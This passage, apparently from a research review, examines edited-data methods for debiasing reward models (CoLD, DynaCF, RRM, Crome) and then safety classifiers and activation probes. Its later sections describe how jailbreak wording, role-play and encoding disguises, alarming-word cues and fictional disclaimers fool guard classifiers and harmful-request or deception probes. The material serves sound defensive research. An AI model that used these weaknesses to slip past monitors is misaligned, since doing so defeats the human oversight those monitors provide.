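The original model got only a quarter of the short-answer pairs right, which is strong evidence of length bias. The corrected model got about half right. We would expect that from a model that ignores length, but also from one that guesses. Its RewardBench score of 50.6% is also close to guessing, and its accuracy on that benchmark's ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. These tests show that the length bias went away, but not that the model learned to judge content instead.

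The policy results are more encouraging. The policy trained on the corrected model nearly doubled the adjusted win rate, and its answers were 45% shorter than those of the policy trained on the original model. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, because the ODIN policy did worse with even shorter answers. The corrected model must have rewarded something useful that the benchmarks missed. But it may also have penalized length, because reinforcement learning cut the policy's answers by almost half, which a reward that ignored length would not directly encourage.

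The result may also depend on how much of the model the developer trains. When Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, accuracy on the short-answer pairs stayed at 24.8%. But Bharadwaj and colleagues changed their models' preferences with the same method and far fewer examples, so the failure may be specific to Kim and colleagues' model or data.

### Correcting the score instead of the data

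Some reward models score each step of a solution, not just the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that such models give mathematical steps higher scores when someone repeats a step or rewrites it in more words. They use lengthened copies to diagnose and test the bias, but don't add them to the training data. CoLD instead changes how the score is computed:

corrected score = r × σ(b) − c × σ(b) − α × length

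Here r is the reward model's ordinary score, between 0 and 1, and b comes from a second, smaller model that estimates the effect of length. The researchers train the two models together. One part of the loss penalizes any correlation between r and length, another rewards a correlation between b and length, and a third fits r × σ(b) to the labels for correct and incorrect steps. They also add noise to the smaller model's input to stop it from learning about correctness. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

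The first two terms combine into (r − c) × σ(b). With c at 1.1, a value that worked well in the experiments, a step with r = 0.9 can lose at most 0.2, while one with r = 0.2 can lose up to 0.9. So if b rises with length, a long step that looks wrong loses much more than a long step that looks right.

For each test problem, the reward model chose among 16 solutions, eight originals and a lengthened copy of each. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, CoLD raised the share of correct choices from 44.8% to 49.2% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 71.0% to 73.8% on GSM-Plus. The chosen solutions were about 40% shorter, but a model can get some of that shortening just by choosing an original over its padded copy. The higher accuracy is better evidence because a copy is almost always right or wrong along with its original, so CoLD must have chosen different solutions, not just shorter versions of the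 same ones.

The gains varied with the model that wrote the solutions. With solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose by only 0.2 points, and adding the correction to another developer's reward model without joint training slightly lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH500 rose more with solutions from two stronger models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

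Zheng and colleagues trained a small policy model (1.5 billion parameters) with the corrected scores. They report that it solved more MATH500 problems, with shorter answers, than a policy trained on the uncorrected scores, but they show this only in a chart.

### Using edits to reweight the original examples

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to probe the reward model. Simple rules remove headings, cut repetition or tone down confident phrases in the chosen answer, and the reward model scores the result. If the model's preference depends on what the rules changed, training gives that example less weight.

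For each example, let m be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and let m′ be its lead after an edit. The method computes a sensitivity and then a weight:

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the preference)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the chosen answer leads by 1.2 and removing its formatting reduces the lead to 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.5, so the example counts half as much as usual. The minimum weight is 0.1, so no example is ignored entirely. After a short period of ordinary training, the method recalculates the weights throughout the rest.

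The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for two sizes of model. Its Hard comparisons give the wrong answer the richer style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

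Accuracy on Hard rose by 8.7 and 4.6 points with almost no loss on Easy, so the models didn't simply learn to prefer plain answers. But the smaller model still has a 41-point gap between Easy and Hard, so style strongly affects its verdicts.

When the researchers computed the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on Hard fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Sensitivities can't predict which examples will encourage a shortcut if the model hasn't yet learned any preferences, so the fixed weights suppressed useful examples.

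Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited pairs directly. Adding them to the loss with a weight of 0.1 lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 73.1 to 72.6, and a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 71.8. Both scores are above the 69.0 from ordinary training. This is weak evidence against CDA, because the differences are small, the edits follow fixed rules, and every edited pair is mixed, with an edited chosen answer and the original rejected answer. The researchers did not train a policy on a DynaCF reward model.

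### When the cue is partly right

These methods work best when the cue has no value, but most of the named cues have some. People preferred the longer version in a third of the length pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and they usually preferred lists. Singhal and colleagues note that length can be a legitimate aim because a longer answer may be more informative. When they balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model lost most of its small advantage over guessing, possibly because length had been one of the few useful signals it had learned.

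A strong length penalty can be as harmful as the bias it corrects. In CoLD, raising the penalty's weight α from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 38.8% when the reward model chose among Llama-3-70B's solutions. At α = 0.1, the penalty for ten extra tokens equalled the whole range of r, so the reward model was choosing solutions mainly for being short.

Developers usually want a reward model to respond to the cue when the prompt calls for it. If a user asks for a detailed explanation of how exercise affects blood pressure, an answer that covers the mechanism should beat a one-sentence summary, but the summary should win if the user asks for one sentence. Training pairs can express this if the same two answers appear under both prompts with opposite labels. In the edited pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the answer with the added cue always loses, whatever the prompt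 asks for. Only the 250 ordinary examples that they added for structure and for jargon could include cases where the list or the technical term was the better choice.

The definition of the cue matters as much as the label. "Length" covers both padding and detail, so a developer who wants to remove only the padding cue has to edit only padding. Kim and colleagues come closer to this by inserting or deleting filler to change length, then using a classifier to check that the meaning is the same. The classifier rejected less than 1% of these edits, so either GPT-4o-mini rarely changed the meaning when editing or the check was too lenient to detect when it did.

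## Can a reward model be taught to ignore cues nobody has named?

Correcting a reward model for length or jargon requires someone to notice the cue first. Correcting for one cue can also make the model rely more on another that was missed. In the linear example with two spurious cues, switching only length in the copies raised the weight on formatting. Two methods, both developed largely at Google DeepMind, are meant to avoid this problem by never editing a cue. RRM (robust reward model) moves existing answers to other prompts, and Crome edits only the attributes that make an answer good.

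### Moving answers to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal graph. The prompt and two answers determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one answer responds to the prompt. The two answers alone determine an artifact, which covers everything that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The annotator's label may depend only on the contextual signal or on both.

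Ordinary preference data can't always distinguish these two cases, because both answers address the prompt and the better one may also have more of the artifact. If the longer answer is preferred in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt.

RRM breaks this link by shuffling. It matches each training example with two others at random, which gives the prompt six candidate answers: its own two and four that were responses to other prompts. These form 15 pairs, and simple rules supply the labels:

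- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands (1 pair).
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that answer wins, even if annotators had rejected it (8 pairs).
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

Every answer also serves as an outsider in two other examples, so it wins four of the new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Its length, layout and phrasing are the same in all eight, so no feature of the answer alone, even one nobody has thought of, predicts the label. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, the chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the longer answer wins about 51% of the time.

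The method needs no rewriting model, so it avoids rewriting errors, but its rules can still produce wrong labels. For example, a polite refusal of one harmful request may also be a good response to another.

Liu and colleagues generated almost 10 million new preference pairs from 700,000 original ones. They took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which was about a third. With the original pairs added, the training set had 2.4 million pairs. The ordinary model and RRM were both versions of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Both were pairwise models, which read two answers together and pick the better one instead of scoring each separately.

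Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which could explain a lack of improvement there but not a four-point loss. Accuracy may have fallen because a model can judge most of the new pairs by topic, so it gets little practice in checking a solution.

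### What happened to the policies

Liu and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers by making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For DPO, the starting policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst for training.

The table shows how often a judge preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with and without an adjustment for length. ODIN is the earlier method with separate outputs for length and quality.

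| Reward model | Use | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

With DPO, the adjusted win rate rose by 19 points but the unadjusted rate by only 2, so the main effect was to shorten answers by 29% without lowering their win rate. Best-of-64 selection improved on both measures. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the DPO policy's score rose from 7.27 to 8.31.

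Removing the ties made almost no difference; the MT-Bench score rose slightly, to 8.44. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an outsider.

Liu and colleagues also planted a cue to see whether RRM would resist it. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers and trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although nothing in its training identified the phrase as a cue.

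### Editing only what makes an answer good

RRM's new pairs teach a model to tell relevant answers from irrelevant ones, but they add no examples of relevant answers that are slightly wrong. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds such examples.

In its causal graph, the true reward depends only on the question and the real attributes, but spurious attributes can be correlated with both through causes that nobody has identified. Srivastava and colleagues expect far fewer real attributes than spurious ones, so they edit the real ones. The procedure has five steps:

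1. **Listing.** Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that matter, with weights. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It then lists things that would raise or lower each attribute.
2. **Editing.** The model improves the rejected answer on one attribute at a time and worsens the chosen answer in the same way, which gives ten edits per question. In one worsened answer, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat. The better version of each answer gets the winning label.
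3. **Checking.** The model compares each edit with its original and rejects it if the target attribute didn't change enough or another attribute changed too.
4. **Making ties.** The procedure places two answers to one question under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In one example, two summaries of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for sending data by cable.
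5. **Filtering.** An ordinary reward model predicts the label of every new pair, and the procedure discards those on which its probability is within 0.2 of the target. A pair with a winner survives if the model gives that winner less than 0.8, and a tie survives if the model gives either answer more than 0.7.

The original dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 60,000 preference pairs. Generating the edits and ties makes it 21 times as large, and checking and filtering then reduce it to about 3.5 times its original size.

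### The combined loss

Let d be the winner's score minus the loser's in a pair with a winner, and let t be the difference between the scores of two tied answers. The reward model minimizes

loss = Σ −log σ(d) + λ × Σ −½[log σ(t) + log σ(−t)]

The first sum covers the original preferences and the content edits, and the second covers the ties. The experiments use λ = 1. The published formula has a minus sign in front of λ, which would reward the model for separating tied answers, but the accompanying text makes clear the aim is to bring them together.

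Suppose the model scores the accurate answer about exercise at 1.0 and the version that says exercise "weakens muscles" at 0.2. Then d is 0.8 and the preference loss is 0.37. When paired with the question about cable standards, the same answers score 0.6 and −0.4, so t is 1.0 and the tie loss is ½ × (0.31 + 1.31) = 0.81, which brings the total loss to 1.18. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.31 for d and 0.23 for t, so the next update would widen the first gap and narrow the second with similar strength.

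An ideal content edit leaves length unchanged, so its loss does not directly change the model's weight on length. It affects that weight indirectly, because as the model gets better at detecting accuracy, length explains less of what remains in the original preferences.

In the first version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the number of content-edited pairs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. With five real attributes, going from 100 spurious ones to 10,000 would require only about twice as many pairs. But the proof assumes that edits are perfect and that spurious attributes don't change when a real one does. They say they added ties because the second assumption fails in practice, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

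### Results on benchmarks

The table compares pairwise reward models, again based on Gemma-2-9b-it. The last column gives accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, where the old cues still predict the preferred response.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |

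Crome did slightly worse than the others on the dataset it was built from and much better on other data, as we would expect from a model that relies less on cues specific to that dataset. On RewardBench, its largest gains over RRM were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). With Bradley–Terry models, which score one answer at a time, its lead over RRM was smaller (2.0 points on RewardBench and 4.1 on reWordBench).

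reWordBench, which alters the wording or format of RewardBench's examples, is the more direct test of cues nobody has named, because Crome never trained on those alterations. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of the transformations themselves, since the original data was not public. In the run that they break down by transformation, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 and by 9.1 points on average.

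But this average depends heavily on three transformations that add "jailbreak" instructions, meant to trick a model into accepting harmful content. Crome gained 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points on these, and an average of about 4 points on the other 20. Since its edits also improved ordinary safety judgements, much of the overall average may come from judging harm better rather than from relying less on style. Crome also lost 31.1 points on a transformation that appends the wrong program to the right one and the right program to the wrong one.

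A test of length gives clearer evidence. Srivastava and colleagues selected 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome got 83.1% of them right, against 68.6% for RRM and 65.3% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy on these pairs was 16 points below its overall accuracy, while Crome's was 5 points below. Some of the short answers are probably refusals of harmful requests, so better safety judgement may have helped Crome here too.

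### Is it the method or the rewriting model?

Crome uses a capable language model to write its training data, so its reward models might just be copying that model's judgments. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge RewardBench directly. It scored 85.0%, about three points below the Crome model trained on its edits. However, they gave Gemini no list of attributes, and the gap might have been smaller if they had.

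They also replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B-IT, a weaker open model, for both the lists and the edits. The reward model then scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, still better than RRM. But its lead on reWordBench shrank from about 8 points to 3, and its accuracy on difficult chat questions (68.8%) was below RRM's (72.0%). The results therefore depend a good deal on the quality of the rewriting model.

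More data doesn't explain the difference. RRM scored about the same when given 50% more training examples, and Crome still reached 86.0% on RewardBench and 73.7% on reWordBench when trained on two thirds of its data. Generating Crome's edits cost about $120, compared with about $300 to train an RRM model.

Better preference data narrowed the gap. With 20,000 questions from the Skywork preference dataset, the ordinary model scored 76.4% on reWordBench, RRM 79.7% and Crome 81.6%. The ordinary model trained on this data outperformed Crome trained on UltraFeedback, so a developer might gain as much from collecting better preferences as from editing poor ones.

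### Did better scores produce better policies?

Crome's advantage over RRM in best-of-N sampling grew with the number of candidates. With 4 candidates, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and RRM's 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32 candidates, it preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and RRM's 22%.

The safety results are less encouraging. On harmful requests from the WildGuardTest benchmark, 39.4% of the answers that Crome picked from 32 candidates were harmful, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. With only two candidates, the figure was about 32% for all three. Having more candidates therefore made all three models pick harmful answers more often, though the increase was smallest for Crome.

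Srivastava and colleagues also trained policies with three rounds of DPO. In each round, the current policy wrote four answers per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst.

| Reward model | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

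Crome had the best adjusted win rate, but its policy's answers were only 4% shorter than those of the ordinary reward model's policy. RRM's policy wrote longer answers than the ordinary one, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found. The two experiments used different preference data and different numbers of rounds, so it is hard to say why their results differed. The results show that a reward model can do well on short answers in a benchmark without making a policy much more concise.

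Neither paper trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes. Three rounds of DPO come closest, but they give the policy few chances to learn what the reward model overrates. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, did use reinforcement learning, with another method that needs no list of cues. They split the reward model's representation in two, allow only one part to determine the score, and train the other to hold information irrelevant to the reward. They report better policies than with existing reward models, but their method doesn't use edited data, so the result is weak evidence about RRM or Crome.

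### A list of real attributes can be wrong too

Crome needs a list of real attributes instead of a list of spurious cues. Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong list by using the same five attributes for every question: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially, so the method depends on the list.

Real lists are likely to contain subtler mistakes. The paper generally treats formatting as spurious, but its list for the global-warming question includes format as a real attribute, which makes sense because the user asked for a table. However, under format, the list also counts it as an improvement to open with a sentence acknowledging the question. Elsewhere, the paper classes openings such as "Sure, I can help you with that" as spurious. A reward model trained on an edit based on this list could learn to favour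 the kind of opening that Crome is supposed to teach it to ignore.

Under the same list, leaving out essential details makes an answer more concise, so an edit that improves conciseness could make the answer worse overall and still get the winning label. In this example, the checking step rejected the edit for conciseness, but it accepted a faulty edit that was meant only to make the chosen answer wordier. That edit added a claim that clearing forests causes warming because more sunlight is reflected, which contradicts the answer's previous sentence. The longer answer deserved to lose, but it was now less accurate as well as less concise.

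Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the lists depend on the model that writes them by comparing lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B-IT for 50 questions. Two other language models judged the overlap. On average, one found that the lists shared 3.7 of five attributes, and the other found 3.5. So on a typical question, at least one of the five attributes depended on the choice of model. Agreement is also weak evidence that the lists are correct, because two language models may share misconceptions about what makes an answer good.

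Crome's results on RewardBench 2 fit the idea that it mainly helps with the qualities on the lists. It was more accurate than RRM on factual questions (65.3% versus 55.8%) and safety (66.7% versus 57.3%), but less accurate on mathematics (61.8% versus 66.1%) and following precise instructions (31.9% versus 37.5%). When a prompt forbids a certain letter, for example, obeying that instruction may matter more than any general quality on a list.

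A reward model won't necessarily follow even a correct list. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on written criteria and learns the weight of each criterion from preferences. A language model supplied those preferences using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this and forbid it because sycophancy was one of the criteria. Crome also trains on the original preferences, but its reward model has no visible weights on criteria, so a similar reversal would be harder to notice.

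### Do off-topic ties teach anything about on-topic answers?

Ties under an unrelated question are supposed to teach a reward model that style doesn't matter. They might instead teach it that style doesn't matter when an answer is irrelevant. Consider a model that uses this rule:

score = relevance × (quality + 0.5 × length)

Suppose a reward model multiplies relevance, which is 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't, by a positive score that rises with quality and length. Every answer paired with an unrelated question then scores zero, so the model fits all of RRM's ties perfectly. It also scores relevant answers above irrelevant ones, as RRM's other pairs require. But it still rewards length when it compares two relevant answers, which is the comparison that matters in practice. If a model could only add relevance, quality and length together, the ties would force the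 weight on length to zero. Neural networks can also multiply them, so they can fit the data whether or not they reward length.

Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing the undesirable one. They write that if a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, the ties teach it to reward bullet points only in answers relevant to the question. Taken literally, this leaves the bias in place for every relevant answer.

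Crome's ablations offer some evidence. They compare versions trained with no ties, with off-topic ties, and with two kinds of on-topic tie. One kind pairs an answer with its paraphrase. The other, called causally aligned, rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one but it keeps its original style. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

| Ties added to the content edits | RewardBench | Difficult chat questions | reWordBench |
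|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Off-topic | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| On-topic, paraphrased | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| On-topic, causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Off-topic and causally aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Off-topic ties helped on RewardBench, with almost all of the gain coming from the difficult chat questions. On reWordBench, where a model has to ignore changes in form, they lowered the lead by about a point, while causally aligned ties raised it by more than three. The one-point drop may be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit there. We would expect this if off-topic ties taught the model little about style in relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues chose off-topic ties for the main method partly because they don't require rewriting answers, which can accidentally change the content.

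Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that relevance is separate from quality. They trained a program to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, on the theory that a relevant answer makes this easier. The reconstruction was better for the original answer than for a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. But when people had preferred one of two answers to the same prompt, the reconstruction was better for the preferred answer only about half the time. A reward model that has learned relevance from RRM's pairs may therefore still need something else to choose between two relevant answers, and it could use length. Adding the reconstruction measure to ordinary preference training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

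Some results suggest that the lesson carries over. In Liu and colleagues' best-of-64 test, all the candidates were answers to the prompt, and RRM's choices were 41% shorter than the ordinary model's. The candidates in the planted-phrase test were also on topic. So RRM became less sensitive to at least two cues in relevant answers. The ties probably contributed little to these effects, since the DPO policy's answers were the same length without them. Training a reward model on only the original preferences and off-topic ties would test the doubt directly, but neither paper does this.

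There is also some evidence that training on one cue can reduce sensitivity to similar ones. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models trained on data augmented with gender-related prefixes (short phrases attached to the text). The models also became less sensitive to prefixes they had not seen in training, but they developed a new bias, a marked preference for text with no prefix.

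It is less clear whether a reward model can learn to ignore a cue that resembles nothing in its training data. RRM can only balance features that occur in its collection of answers, and a policy may later produce others. In the first version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues list Crome's handling of entirely new kinds of cue as an open empirical question.

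## Does the method work for monitors and safety classifiers?

A reward model compares answers, but a safety classifier or monitor has to decide whether to flag each one. It can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or miss something harmful. Edited data can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so each rate needs to be checked separately.

### Toxicity and hate speech

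Researchers first tried edited data on classifiers for abusive comments. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The word "gay" was relatively common in toxic training comments, so it had become a cue for toxicity.

Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. For one version, they added copies of comments in which a program had swapped identity terms, and kept the labels unchanged. For another, they penalized differences between the scores of a comment and its copy, which works much like a tie label for a reward model. They then swapped terms in short comments from another forum and measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity. Ideally, this change would be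 zero for non-toxic comments.

| Training | Non-toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, new terms | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| With swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| With the strongest penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Swapped copies barely helped on non-toxic comments, possibly because random swaps weaken the association between a term and toxicity without removing it. Suppose 60% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% for each of 34 other terms, and all the terms are equally common. Adding one randomly swapped copy of each comment would lower the figure for "gay" only to 35%.

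The penalty almost eliminated the effect of the terms it covered, but it also made the classifier miss more toxic comments that contained identity terms. It missed 83 that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. In 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so swapping the terms changes the correct label. Overall performance didn't reveal the change because it was almost identical for the two classifiers.

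In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied edits that change an example's label, such as rewriting a sexist post to be harmless. Edits made up about half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. As in the group's earlier study, *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), the edits replaced original examples instead of adding to them, so extra data could not explain any gain.

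The researchers tested the classifiers on posts from other datasets that mention gender or identity, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to be difficult. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Test | False alarms without edits | False alarms with edits | Misses without edits | Misses with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, other datasets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
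| Sexism, other datasets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Misses fell on all four tests, but false alarms rose on three. On posts from other datasets, misses fell by more than false alarms rose, so the classifiers got better at telling the two classes apart. On the sexism cases in HateCheck, false alarms rose as much as misses fell, which could also happen if a classifier that flags posts at random simply flagged more of them.

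Sen and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to edits of identity words. If an editor makes "Women can't drive" harmless by changing "Women" to "Some people", the classifier learns from the pair that mentioning women makes a post sexist. Classifiers trained only on such edits had the highest false-alarm rates on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score. The full set of hate-speech edits was already varied, and 55% of them changed emotional words. This may be why the classifier trained on them stopped flagging sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims".

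For detecting harmful language, *People Make Better Edits* (2023) favours human-written edits over those from language models. That comparison predates current models.

### Harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary

Classifiers that screen prompts for chatbots have the same difficulty with words such as "malware", which appear in both attacks and legitimate security work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes an open classifier designed to address this problem. For each of its narrow categories of harm, the developers generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts with the same topic and similar vocabulary. For arson, a harmless prompt might be a question about how investigators detect accelerants. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role-play or unusual encodings, to both sides, so that a disguise alone would not predict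 the label.

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model (0.8 billion parameters) raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one table gives 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses, and another gives 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra size reduced. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, about 98% of the smaller model's flags would be false alarms if only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

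The smaller model's average F1, a score that reflects both false alarms and misses, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open classifier. But the report includes no version trained without the pairs, so the advantage could come from other parts of the data. The developers also used training data from ToxicChat and WildGuard, whose test sets are among the seven benchmarks, and the model's largest leads were on those two.

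The company reviewed 1,420 of its models' errors and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the false alarms, were caused by mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Correcting these labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. However, the company judged the labels by its own policy and reviewed only errors, so any wrong labels that had worked in the models' favour stayed in the results.

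HaloGuard's multilingual training shows how editing can create a new cue. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They then translated both sides of each pair, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. The table shows the smaller model's error rates in a multilingual test.

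| Language group | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Most of the training prompts in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages were harmless, so a simple link between language and label can't explain the false alarms. The report attributes them to a shortage of training examples in these languages near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

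Evidence from other safety classifiers is limited. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the idea to images. Its edited pairs exposed weaknesses in vision-language models and helped train guard models from fewer examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used label-preserving rewrites, such as changes of tense, and reports that augmentation alone had little effect on performance on ToxicChat.

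Automatic editing can also leave harmful text labelled as safe. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote unsafe answers to make them safe. The rewrites often removed dangerous details, but one kept the content and added a line calling the scenario fictional. A classifier trained on that rewrite with a "safe" label could learn to allow harmful content that carries a disclaimer.

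### Detectors that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Because the model computes these anyway, running a probe takes little extra compute. Since activations carry information about meaning, a probe might seem less likely than a text classifier to rely on wording.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes trained to detect harmful requests relied heavily on wording. The probes were at least 98% accurate on test data from the same sources as their training data. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from a different source, they missed between 69.5% and 100% of the requests, depending on the language model and the training data. They wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of a new set of harmless requests.

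To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure, false alarms fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

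The language models were much better at this task than the probes. When the researchers asked them directly whether requests were harmful, they classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench. The probes had therefore failed to capture this ability.

Adding the harmless rewrites to the training data would be a natural remedy, but Wang and colleagues used them only for testing. Their results show that probes need correcting, but not whether CDA would correct them.

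David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved probes without editing the training examples. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They trained each probe with one dataset left out, then measured how reliably it scored that dataset's harmful prompts above its harmless ones. The instruction raised this measure by up to about four points on average. On two of the three models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the probes detect harmfulness itself.

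Deception probes come closer to CDA because researchers often train them on contrasting pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a method that puts the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to predict which instruction came before the statement, using the activations during the statement. The method leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe trains on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false.

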